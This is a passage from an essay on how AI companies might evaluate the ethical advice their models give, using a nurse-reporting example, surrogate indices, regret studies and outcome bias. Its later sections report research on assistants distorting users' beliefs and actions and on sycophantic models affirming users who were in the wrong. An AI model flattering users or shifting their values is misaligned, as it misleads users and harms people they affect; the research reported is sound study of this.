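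Precautions like these also limit what researchers can learn from a trial. The filter removed the advice most likely to hurt people, so the reassuring results apply only to filtered advice. Similarly, a company that randomized only the answers it considered safe would learn little about the answers that worried it most.

Medical researchers usually accept random assignment only when experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. By this standard, the company must not tell half the nurses to ignore a falsified record, since the Code requires them to act and patients could be hurt. But it could advise half of them to report to the ward manager and half to the hospital pharmacist, if nobody knows which route works better. It could also suggest calling the union in half of the answers. Trials like these could show which way of reporting protects patients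 with the least harm to nurses. They could not test whether nurses have a duty to report at all, because the company has to assume an answer to that question to run them.

A consequentialist might think this too cautious. If the model's usual advice is wrong, it harms every nurse who asks, whereas a trial would give it to only half of them and would reveal the mistake. Companies also change their models' advice whenever they release a new version, usually for everybody at once. If a company would be content to release either of two versions, then giving each to half the users means that everyone gets advice she might have received anyway. This is a good argument for comparing two versions that the company considers equally good. It is much less persuasive when the company believes that one of the answers is wrong, because the nurses who get that answer are put at risk for the benefit of others.

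Choosing the advice at random can also be dishonest, even when both answers are defensible. Someone who asks what she ought to do expects her adviser's honest judgement, so the model deceives her if it presents a randomly chosen answer as the conclusion of its reasoning. It could instead say that there are two reasonable ways to proceed and suggest starting with one of them, but advice this tentative would probably influence fewer nurses. If it changed the behaviour of 10% of them instead of 25%, the difference in average wellbeing would shrink from 0.05 to 0.02, and the company would need 39,000 nurses per group rather than 6,300.

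Asking for consent beforehand and explaining the trial afterwards would help. Akbulut and colleagues told all their participants, including those who dropped out, which condition they had been in, and offered to delete their data. They also ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, found that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and corrected its instructions before the main study. A company could take all of these steps. However, a nurse who learns after three months that her advice was assigned at random can withdraw her questionnaire, but she can't take back the report she made. That report also affects her colleague and her patients, who never had the chance to consent to the trial.

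Instead of assigning advice, a company might study differences that already exist in the advice its model gives. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two nurses who describe the same facts can receive different advice. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that swapping the order of the options can also reverse a model's verdict, but order would be a poor substitute for random assignment because a nurse may first mention the option she already prefers. Differences caused only by the model's randomness would be much better because they have nothing to do with the nurse. The company could follow up both groups without deciding to give anyone worse advice. But once it knows that its model gives nurses opposite verdicts by chance, it would be hard to justify leaving the model unchanged just to collect more data.

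## Results that arrive after months or years

A company that follows up nurses who got different advice must choose when to survey them. In the earlier invented surveys, nurses who reported were less satisfied than silent nurses after three months but more satisfied after a year. Suppose the company knows the true effect of reporting on life satisfaction, on the 0-to-10 scale, over a longer period, again using invented figures.

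| Time since the report | Effect on the nurse | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | −0.8 | Colleagues avoid her, and she doesn't know what managers will do |
| Six months | −0.1 | The inquiry is over and she has moved to another ward |
| Three years | +0.4 | Her new team trusts her, while some nurses who kept quiet got the blame when an audit found the false records |

If the effect changes steadily between these dates, it turns positive after about a year, and the gains make up for the early losses after about two and a half years. The UK trial of personal advice last measured people after two to three weeks. A trial of that length would have measured these nurses near their lowest point.

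Outcomes can also look good at first and bad later. A nurse who keeps quiet may feel relieved for months, until a patient gets hepatitis C. Because a survey on any one date could be misleading, the company might survey people several times. But then it could pick the result it likes best, so it should decide which date counts before it sees the data.

### Which answer deserves the credit

Over three years, the nurse will probably consult the model again. She may ask how to word her statement, whether to accept a transfer and whether to contact the colleague after the hearing. If she is doing well at the end, it will be hard to tell which of the model's answers helped, if any. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem.

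If the company randomizes the first answer, it can still compare everyone who was told "report" with everyone who was told "ask her first", however much happened afterwards. But the difference in outcomes will include the effects of everything the first answer led to, including the model's later advice. If reporting worked out well mainly because the model later referred nurses to their union, the result may not hold for a model that doesn't do so.

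The company could randomize the later answers too. Ten questions with two possible answers each produce $2^{10}=1{,}024$ sequences of advice. The company could estimate the average effect of each answer without a separate group for each sequence, just as the UK trial varied three features of the advice at once. It would need far more people to learn which answers work well together.

Waiting also makes a lasting effect harder to detect. Suppose advice changes wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations after two weeks but only 0.05 after three years, because other events gradually outweigh it. Scores from before the conversation become less useful for reducing noise over that time. If their correlation with later scores falls from 0.8 to 0.5, then by the earlier formulas the two-week survey needs about 570 people per group and the three-year survey about 4,700.

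### Who is left after a year

Those 4,700 people have to answer the last survey, but many people who start a study don't finish it. For *Living with AI Companions*, researchers recruited American users of Character.AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Between September 2024 and September 2025, 1,182 people completed the first survey. About a year later, 439 of them (37.1%) completed the second.

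Both surveys measured wellbeing with six statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", which people rated from 1 to 7. They also asked how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. The second survey added a question about time spent with other people in person.

Heavy chatbot use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, after the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing and current use. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower wellbeing. This indirect link was small, with an extra standard deviation of intensity at the start associated with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower. In the researchers' analysis, the link was mainly explained by less time with other people.

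Dropout makes even a simple average hard to interpret. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second average covers only those of the original 1,182 people who returned. People with higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to return. Each extra standard deviation of wellbeing lowered the odds of returning by about 27%, and each extra standard deviation of chatbot use lowered them by about 37%. Some of the apparent fall may therefore reflect who answered the second survey.

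The researchers couldn't contact most of the missing people, because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific. An AI company would have a similar problem with users who had closed their accounts.

The researchers used a method called the Heckman correction. They first estimated each person's probability of returning from details such as age, wellbeing, chatbot use and the number of tasks the person had completed on Prolific. If this probability is $\Phi(z)$, the area under a bell curve to the left of $z$, they then calculated

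$$\lambda=\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the height of the curve at $z$. This number is about 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.0 for someone with a 37% chance. They included it in their models of wellbeing, so that it could account for unmeasured traits that affected both returning and wellbeing.

The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. The number of completed tasks is a reasonable candidate. It strongly predicted who returned, and the researchers left it out of the wellbeing models. They acknowledge that the correction cannot remove all bias from factors they did not observe.

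For advice, the worst case is that people drop out because of what the advice did to them. Suppose 1,000 nurses report a colleague. Of these, 200 lose their careers and would rate their lives at 3, and the other 800 would rate theirs at 7, for an average of 6.2. Another 1,000 nurses ask the colleague first and all end up at 6.5. Half of the nurses answer the survey, except that only 10% of those who lost their careers do. The average among the reporters who answer is

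$$\frac{20\times3+400\times7}{420}\approx6.8$$

Reporting was the worse choice, but it now appears to be the better one. Scores from the first survey may do little to correct this, because the nurses who later lost their careers may have scored much like everyone else at the time.

### When the model has already been replaced

By the time a three-year survey produces results, the company will probably have stopped offering the model that gave the advice. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the leading model has changed 17 times since February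 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The one-year gap between the Character.AI surveys is about seven times as long as that median lead.

A model can stay in use after it loses the lead, so release dates are a better guide to how quickly advice might change. Epoch AI lists release dates of 24 November 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5 February 2026 for 4.6, 16 April for 4.7 and 28 May for 4.8. If the nurse had asked Opus 4.5 on the day it was released, two newer versions would have been out by the time she answered a six-month survey, and a third would have followed four days later.

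Data on an old model can still be useful, because what happened to the nurse depended on the advice she got, not on which model gave it. The company could give the old questions to the new model, and if it recommends the same thing for the same reasons, the old results are probably relevant. If the old model advised going to the pharmacist in 10% of cases and the new one does so in 60%, the company can give more weight to the old pharmacist cases. But if the old model never suggested calling the union, the company can't tell from its users' results whether that would have been better.

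Findings about the world, such as how often managers punish nurses who report, should also hold for a new model, as long as hospitals have not changed. Results are less likely to carry over if they depended on the old model's tone, its memory of earlier conversations or how much people trusted it. The Character.AI researchers had a related problem. Without access to the company's update records, they could not tell whether the chatbots had changed between the two surveys.

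### Predicting the late result from early ones

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome that nobody can wait for. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure the size of a tumour instead of waiting to see how long patients live. In Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, the method combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. An AI company could apply it like this:

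1. Give nurses different advice at random, and measure their mood and the support they get from colleagues after two months.
2. Find a second group of nurses whose mood and support someone measured after two months and whose life satisfaction someone measured after three years. The company doesn't need to know what advice they received.
3. Use the second group to work out how well the early measurements, together with facts such as age and earlier wellbeing, predict life satisfaction after three years. This prediction is the surrogate index.
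4. Calculate the index for each nurse in the experiment and compare the averages of the two advice groups.

In the simplest version, the estimated late effect is $\gamma_1\Delta_1+\gamma_2\Delta_2$. Each $\Delta$ is the effect of the advice on an early measurement, and each $\gamma$ is how much a one-point rise in that measurement adds to the predicted late score. If following the advice to report lowers mood by 0.6 points and support by 0.4, and the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, the estimate is

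$$0.2\times(-0.6)+0.4\times(-0.4)=-0.28$$

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed people for nine years. They hid the late results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. The programme had raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares the predictions with simple early estimates, made by assuming that the average effect so far will last.

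| Quarters of data | Simple early reading | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the simple reading was almost twice the true effect because the programme helped most at the beginning, while the index was already close to the true effect. This is impressive, but the index predicted later employment largely from earlier employment, in sites with similar programmes. It is probably harder to predict how a nurse's life will be going after three years from her mood after two months.

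The method also worked fairly well for business decisions in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix. The index and a two-month test agreed about statistical significance roughly 95% of the time, but most tests found no significant effect, which makes agreement easier. Of the changes the index would have led Netflix to adopt, 79% also passed the two-month test. The index missed 35% of all the changes that passed that test. The study measured long-term outcomes at two months, which is still early in the nurse's case.

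### How early costs can mislead the index

The index gives the true late effect only under three assumptions. The first is that nothing else explains the difference between the advice groups, which random assignment ensures. The second, called comparability, is that nurses in the two data sets who have the same backgrounds and early scores have the same later prospects. The third is surrogacy, which Athey and colleagues write as

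$$W\perp Y\mid S,X$$

Here $W$ is the advice, $Y$ the late outcome, $S$ the early measurements and $X$ the nurse's background. For nurses with the same background and early scores, knowing which advice each got must not help predict how they fare later. This means the advice can affect the late outcome only through the early measurements.

Advice to report a colleague could easily break this assumption. Most nurses who are unhappy at work have lasting reasons for it, such as a bad manager, so low scores after two months predict low scores after three years. A nurse who has just reported a colleague may have the same low scores because of an inquiry that will soon end. She may also benefit later in ways her early scores don't reflect, such as not being blamed in an audit. The index would predict a loss of 0.28 points from reporting, and a company that relied on it would drop the advice, even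 though the real effect after three years was the gain of 0.4 in the first table.

The opposite error is also possible, as Athey and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. If people who click on ordinary advertisements often buy the product, an index based on clicks will predict high sales for a misleading advertisement that attracts many clicks but no buyers. Similarly, soothing advice to say nothing could raise a nurse's mood for two months. Early measures can even rise while the late outcome falls, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox.

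More early measurements can reduce the error. The company could ask whether the inquiry has ended, whether the colleague is in treatment and whether the nurse still thinks she did the right thing. Some companies use a much simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the simplest surrogate as the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. With any positive factor, an early loss always predicts a late loss, so a company using this method would never identify advice that hurts at first and helps later.

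A company can also work out how badly surrogacy would have to fail before its conclusion changed. If the part of the effect that bypasses the early measurements is at most $c$ points in either direction, and the other assumptions hold, the true effect lies within $c$ points of the estimate. With an estimate of −0.28, the company can say that reporting lowers later satisfaction only if it has good reason to think that $c$ is below 0.28, and that reason cannot come from the early data. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched known long-term results, but for ethical advice someone would first have to wait for those results.

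### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Another way to avoid waiting is to simulate the years that follow the advice. Liang and colleagues simulated what follows a single purchase when they trained their shopping chatbot. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole lifetimes to study advice on spending and investing.

Researchers asked roughly 1,000 adults to write prompts describing their situation and seeking financial advice. They then simulated people from age 22 to 89, who could die earlier, lose their jobs or live through a market slump. At each stage, the simulated people asked a language model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, questions based on the real prompts and followed its advice. The researchers compared the results with what people actually do and with the advice the models gave in response to detailed prompts written by academics.

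The advice was mostly good. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that most virtual people over 30 built up meaningful savings and many retired with more than $1 million, whereas around 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. The models handled changes in people's circumstances less well. They told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings, and told retired people to spend their money too slowly.

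Small differences in advice added up over a lifetime. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that following the advice given in response to women's prompts left people with roughly $50,000 less at age 60 than following the advice given in response to men's. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the gap in recommended shareholdings to differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third to the models treating prompts differently when only the stated gender changed.

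A simulation of this kind avoids several problems with surveys. Nobody drops out, and a company can rerun the same life with one answer changed to see what difference it makes. The company can also test a new model before releasing it. The main drawback is a lack of realism, because the virtual people did exactly what the models recommended and the study did not measure how real people put the advice into practice.

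The researchers also had a realistic model of how incomes, jobs, investments and taxes change over a lifetime, and a standard for good decisions from economists' life-cycle theory. With that standard, they could judge a cut in spending too sharp. A company simulating the nurse's life would have neither the model nor the standard. There is no similar theory for deciding how much loyalty a nurse owes a colleague, or how many months of hostility she should accept to protect her patients.

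Even in finance, where the simulation could measure a gap in dollars, that measurement was not enough to show whether the gap was a mistake. Choukhmane told Vereckey that the models' different treatment of identical prompts could reflect bias or reasonable inferences about how circumstances differ by gender. To decide, the researchers needed a framework for how advice should vary between groups, and he said that no accepted one existed.

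## Regret as evidence that advice was wrong

Where experts have no accepted standard, a company could ask people who followed the advice whether they regret following it. Regret looks more informative than a wellbeing score because it concerns the decision itself rather than life in general. In the mock online shop, shoppers' regret differed clearly between the two chatbots, but they only had to decide whether to return a purchase. A nurse who says she regrets reporting a colleague could mean several things.

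### Regretting a result, a decision or a wrong

Suppose the model advises the nurse to report, and her colleague turns out to be innocent but loses her job during the inquiry. The nurse might say:

- "I'm sorry she lost her job." The nurse regrets a result, and may still think that she had no better option.
- "I wish I had spoken to her first." She regrets a decision, because she would now prefer to have made a different one.
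- "I treated her unfairly." She judges that she acted wrongly.

Regretting a decision is different from thinking it was wrong. A nurse may wish she had gone to the hospital pharmacist because it would have been quicker, without thinking that she wronged anyone. Another nurse, who kept quiet and later won a promotion, may admit that her silence was wrong and still be glad of it. If a questionnaire's only question is "Do you regret your decision?", the first nurse would answer yes and the second would answer no, even though only the second did something wrong.

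The British philosopher Bernard Williams showed in *Moral Luck* (1976) that even intense and fitting regret need not be a sign of wrongdoing. His example works like this:

1. A lorry driver takes every reasonable care but runs over a child.
2. Anyone who hears about it can regret the child's death. The driver feels something more, because he is the one who killed the child, and he may want to do something for the family. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret.
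3. Other people tell the driver that he was not at fault, and they are right. But they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander.
4. So a person can feel agent-regret, and be right to feel it, after doing nothing wrong.

The nurse whose innocent colleague lost her job may, like the driver, feel agent-regret without having done anything wrong. If a developer trained a model to avoid causing this feeling in users, the model would learn to steer them away from any act that might hurt someone. The most conscientious users would also have the most influence on the model, because they feel agent-regret most readily.

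Williams thought some results bear on whether a choice was justified. He imagined a painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. If an injury on the way stops him from ever painting, his project fails, but the failure doesn't show that he was wrong about his gift. If he gets there and turns out to have no talent, he loses the only thing that could have justified leaving. Even if he succeeds, his family may still have a fair complaint against him.

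A company could use the same test. If the nurse loses her job because the hospital closes her ward to save money, that would not affect her reasons for reporting, but learning that the record was accurate after all would remove the main one. An interviewer would therefore need to ask what went wrong before counting her regret against the advice.

### Why later gladness need not justify a choice

A company might also take the opposite attitude as a sign of success. If users are glad they followed the advice, it seems natural to conclude that the advice was good. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why this can be a mistake. By being glad, she means preferring what happened to the alternative, which a person can do without feeling happy. One of her examples is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking about having a child:

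1. The girl should wait. If she has a child now, it will be much harder for her to get an education and to be a good mother.
2. If she does have a child now, she will love him and be glad that she had him. Her gladness will be reasonable, and it will not rest on any false belief.
3. If she waits, she will love a different child and be glad that she waited. Reasoning from future gladness would therefore tell her both to have a child now and to wait.
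4. Someone might reply that both choices must then be reasonable. Harman disagrees, because the girl's life will go so much better if she waits.
5. The later preference is reasonable because of a love that the girl does not yet have. It would not be a reasonable preference now, so it cannot show that she should have a child now.

Harman argues against the principle that people should adopt now any preference they expect to reasonably hold later, if they will then be at least as well informed and as good at judging. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth. But preferences can reasonably change when we come to love different people, even if nobody has learned anything new.

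Measuring how glad people are about their choices would not solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary will be mildly glad if she decides against it, but if she has the child, she will find the thought of the child not existing unbearable. A survey that measured strength of approval would therefore favour having the child, which Harman thinks Mary should not do.

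Harman still thinks that gladness is usually good evidence. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works on her paper tonight instead of going to a film, because working is the better choice. She concludes that gladness supports a choice unless something defeats it. She lists four defeaters: the gladness is unreasonable, it comes from misleading evidence, it comes from love for someone, or it comes from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. An interviewer could ask about some of these. If a man followed a model's advice to stay in his marriage and tells the interviewer he is glad because he now has a daughter, his gladness is weak evidence that the advice was right.

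Regret may be slightly better evidence than gladness. Harman looks for a case in which someone reasonably wishes she had not done something, even though she should have done it and it was best in every way she should care about. She considers torture but finds no convincing example, and leaves the question open. However, she uses "regret" to mean a settled preference for the alternative, held by someone who is judging at least as well as before. A nurse who writes "I regret it" after a bad shift may only mean that something about reporting was painful, which Harman treats as a different kind of regret.

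### Choices that change the person who judges them

The American philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire:

1. You have one chance to become a vampire, and you can never change back. Friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that they would not want to be human again.
2. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one.
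3. Becoming one would also change what you care about. You may now find drinking blood disgusting, but as a vampire you would enjoy it.
4. Your friends' reports therefore tell you how vampires rate being vampires. They do not tell you whether to decide by your present preferences or by the ones you would acquire.

Paul thinks that real choices, such as having a first child, can have the same structure. She concludes that people can't make these choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining each future and picking the one they would like best, but that they can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Critics reply that other people's reports can at least indicate how likely a person is to be satisfied. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether a person's present or future preferences should count if the two conflict.

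Suppose a woman asks a model whether she should give up her career to care for her father, who has dementia, and it says she should. Three years later, she thinks her old ambitions were shallow and is grateful for the advice. If she had kept her job and paid for a carer, she might now think that giving up her career would have been a pointless sacrifice. She would approve of either choice, so her approval can't show which advice was better.

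### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for regret in real conversations while studying how AI assistants may weaken people's control over their own lives. They sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, over one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. This definition does not depend on good or bad luck.

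The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as pure coding help. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how likely each of these was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from none to severe.
3. Where it rated the risk as moderate or severe, it also looked for explicit signs in the conversation that the harm had come about.
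4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarized them, so that researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

Anthropic estimates that severe risk occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Signs of actual harm were less common than severe risk.

| Type of harm | What the model had to find | Share of conversations |
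|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The user acted on a false belief that Claude had encouraged, or clearly stated a new or stronger conviction | 0.048% |
| Distorted actions | The user acted because of Claude, and regretted or disowned the action | 0.018% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user adopted a moral view because of Claude, and regretted or disowned it | None found |

These shares amount to about 720 conversations with distorted beliefs and 270 with distorted actions. In one group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it at once, and some described rejection or damaged relationships. In another group of about 50, people had come to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, but most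 still expressed their beliefs rather than regret.

Regret was bound to be common among the distorted actions, because the model counted an action as distorted only if the user regretted or disowned it. The rules for beliefs had no such requirement, so this contrast doesn't show that people generally regret bad actions more than false beliefs. The study does show that people can act on a false belief, suffer for it and still not regret it.

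Sharma and colleagues found no distorted value judgements, but they say this is not evidence that there were none, partly because users may change without noticing. They also had less reason to trust this part of the search, because they refined the instructions for beliefs and actions using a handful of known cases but found no case of a distorted value judgement to use in the same way.

Under the rules, the model should treat a user's change of moral view as genuine moral learning if she feels that the new view is truly hers. This is sensible, because people do learn from conversations, but it means that the study would also count her as having learned if Claude had thoroughly persuaded her of a mistaken view.

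### How users rated the risky conversations

The researchers also analysed 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those with distorted beliefs still had above-average ratings, but those with distorted actions had ratings well below average. Sharma and colleagues attribute these low ratings to regret, which was often among the signs of harm. They also report low ratings for distorted value judgements, but this figure is hard to interpret because they had found no positive examples when they developed that part of the search.

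People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less risky answer to the same question. The main sample also covers only one company's website. It misses any regret that users did not type into the same conversation, so the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably lower bounds. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model's ratings of risk and related factors were within one level of a human's about 96% of the time, but matched exactly only 74% of the time.

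### What the absence of regret can show

People are most likely to express regret about mistakes they can notice. Someone who sends a message in words that are not his own may find out within minutes that it has gone badly. But a person who has adopted a new moral standard will judge his actions by it, so there is no obvious moment when he would discover a mistake.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a piece of advice was wrong, and that 10% of users express regret even after good advice because things turned out badly. With messages to a former partner, perhaps 70% of users express regret after bad advice. If a user expresses none, the chance that the advice was wrong falls to

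$$\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.9}\approx 8\%$$

Now suppose the advice tends to change people's standards, so that only 10% express regret after bad advice. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.9}=20\%$$

The user's silence gives the developer no evidence about whether the advice was bad. If bad advice were so persuasive that only 2% of users regretted it, the absence of regret would slightly raise the chance that the advice was bad, to about 21%. A company that measured quality by low regret could therefore end up favouring the advice that changed its users most.

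### Outcome bias

Luck affects people's judgements even when they are clearly judging the decision. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person could have known when making it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) gave students cases such as that of a 55-year-old man whose chest pain stops him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate.

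On these figures, the operation gives him an average of $0.92\times15=13.8$ more years, compared with 10 without it. That average is the same whether or not he survives, but students rated the decision as better when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that he had died. They understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had. The students the researchers asked also said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

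*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first of the original experiments with 692 people online and again found outcome bias.

Knowing the outcome seems to distort ethical judgements too. *No Harm, No Foul* (2008), by Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Max Bazerman, describes a drug researcher who puts four excluded patients back into his analysis because he thinks their data are sound. The drug later kills six people. In another version, he invents the data for four patients and the drug is safe. People who read about the deaths judged the researcher more harshly, although inventing data is worse. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed misconduct in other research, which she denies, so independent evidence is especially useful here.

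*Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń (2023), reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. When people learned that an act had caused harm, they thought the harm had been more probable all along, and they judged the person who did it more negligent and more blameworthy.

These studies asked people to judge somebody else's decision, so they don't show how strongly outcomes affect regret about one's own. The effect could be large. Suppose 200 nurses describe the same facts to a model and follow its advice to report a colleague for suspected theft. Inquiries confirm a theft in half the cases and clear the colleague in the other half, and nobody could have told the cases apart beforehand. If 10% of nurses regret reporting when the inquiry confirms a theft and 50% when it clears the colleague, the gap of 40 percentage points is due to luck.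 A developer who graded the advice by whether each nurse regretted reporting would reward the model in some cases and punish it in others for identical advice.

Judging a decision partly by its outcome is not always a bias, however. Baron and Hershey told their students the exact risk, whereas the nurse can only guess how likely her managers are to punish her. If they do punish her, she has reason to think the risk was higher than she believed. If half of all nurses who report are punished, the model should have warned them of the risk.

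### Asking "given what you knew then"

One fix is to ask the nurse whether she made the right decision given what she knew at the time. This makes clear that the question is about the decision and not the result, but it probably won't remove the bias. Baron and Hershey's students already accepted that they should ignore outcomes, but still failed to. Gino, Moore and Bazerman found that an analytic frame of mind could overcome the effect, and Kneer and Skoczeń found that some of their three methods for reducing it were promising but others failed. The wording may help, but a company would have to test it.

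Memory is another obstacle. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were. They report in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) that when people later believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A nurse whose managers punished her may likewise feel that she always knew they would. To avoid relying on her memory, the company could ask her to predict the result before she acts. It could also show the conversation to other nurses without telling them what happened next, though their judgements would lack whatever she learned by living with the decision.

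The question can also lead the company to overlook bad advice. If the model told the nurse that her managers would certainly protect her, she may say, correctly, that reporting was sensible given what she knew, but the model was wrong to assure her of protection. To judge the advice, the company has to ask what information the model could have had and what it should have told her, and she may be unable to answer either question.

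Even when the nurse is asked about what she knew then, she still answers from her present values, including any she took from the model. The company could ask users what matters to them before they get any advice, then ask again later and compare the answers. This would show that the nurse's standard had changed, but someone would still have to judge whether she had learned something or the model had misled her.

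## People affected by the advice who are never measured

Even a nurse who remembers everything and has kept her old values can judge the advice only by what she knows, and the hospital may never tell her what happened to her colleague or the patients. Ethical questions often involve people like the colleague and the patients, but the AI system hears only the user's side, and a company that follows up on the advice usually has contact details only for the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Most of those who sought it presumably described someone who had no chance to respond.

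### How leaving people out reverses the verdict

Suppose a company somehow knew how reporting a false record, rather than staying silent about it, affects everyone involved. These invented figures are changes in life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale.

| Who | People | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Colleague | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Patients | 60 | +0.2 | +12 |
| Everyone | 62 | | +7 |

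Measuring a few more people can make the estimate worse. If the company surveys only the nurses who use its model, it will find an average loss of 1 point and count this against the advice to report. If it also surveys the colleague, the measured loss grows to 5 points, which is even further from the true total.

In the total of +7, many small gains to patients outweigh the colleague's large loss, which Scanlon would not allow. He might still favour reporting if the patients' 12 points went to two people, 6 each.

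Surveying more users would not correct the error. Suppose nurses' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the company compares two groups of $n$ nurses. If it treats the result as an estimate of the effect on everyone, its average squared error is

$$\underbrace{(-1-7)^2}_{\text{from leaving people out}}+\underbrace{\frac{2\times2^2}{n}}_{\text{from chance}}=64+\frac{8}{n}$$

With 100 nurses per group, the error is 64.08 and a typical 95% interval runs from −1.55 to −0.45. With 10,000 per group, the error is 64.0008 and the interval runs from −1.06 to −0.94. The larger sample would make the company much more confident in its estimate but would barely reduce the error.

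Measuring the patients would take a separate, large study. If their scores vary as much as the nurses', a gain of 0.2 points is 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 1,600 patients per group by the earlier formula.

### Advice that flatters the user

Leaving people out of the measurements can also make bad advice look good, if it pleases the user at someone else's expense. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user said. For example, if someone admits doing something wrong, it may reply that they did what was right for them.

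Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of prompts. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions in 39% of cases. The paper describes the models' average rate as 48% higher. This means percentage points, since The Decoder reports that individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human rate. The average model therefore endorsed roughly 87% of the actions, more than twice as many as people did. These rates cover only the answers that explicitly took a side.

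The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested how such answers affect users. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four posts like those from the forum, then read a reply that affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a flattering or critical model. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group's ratings were than the other group's, on a scale from 1 to 7.

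| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Making amends included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

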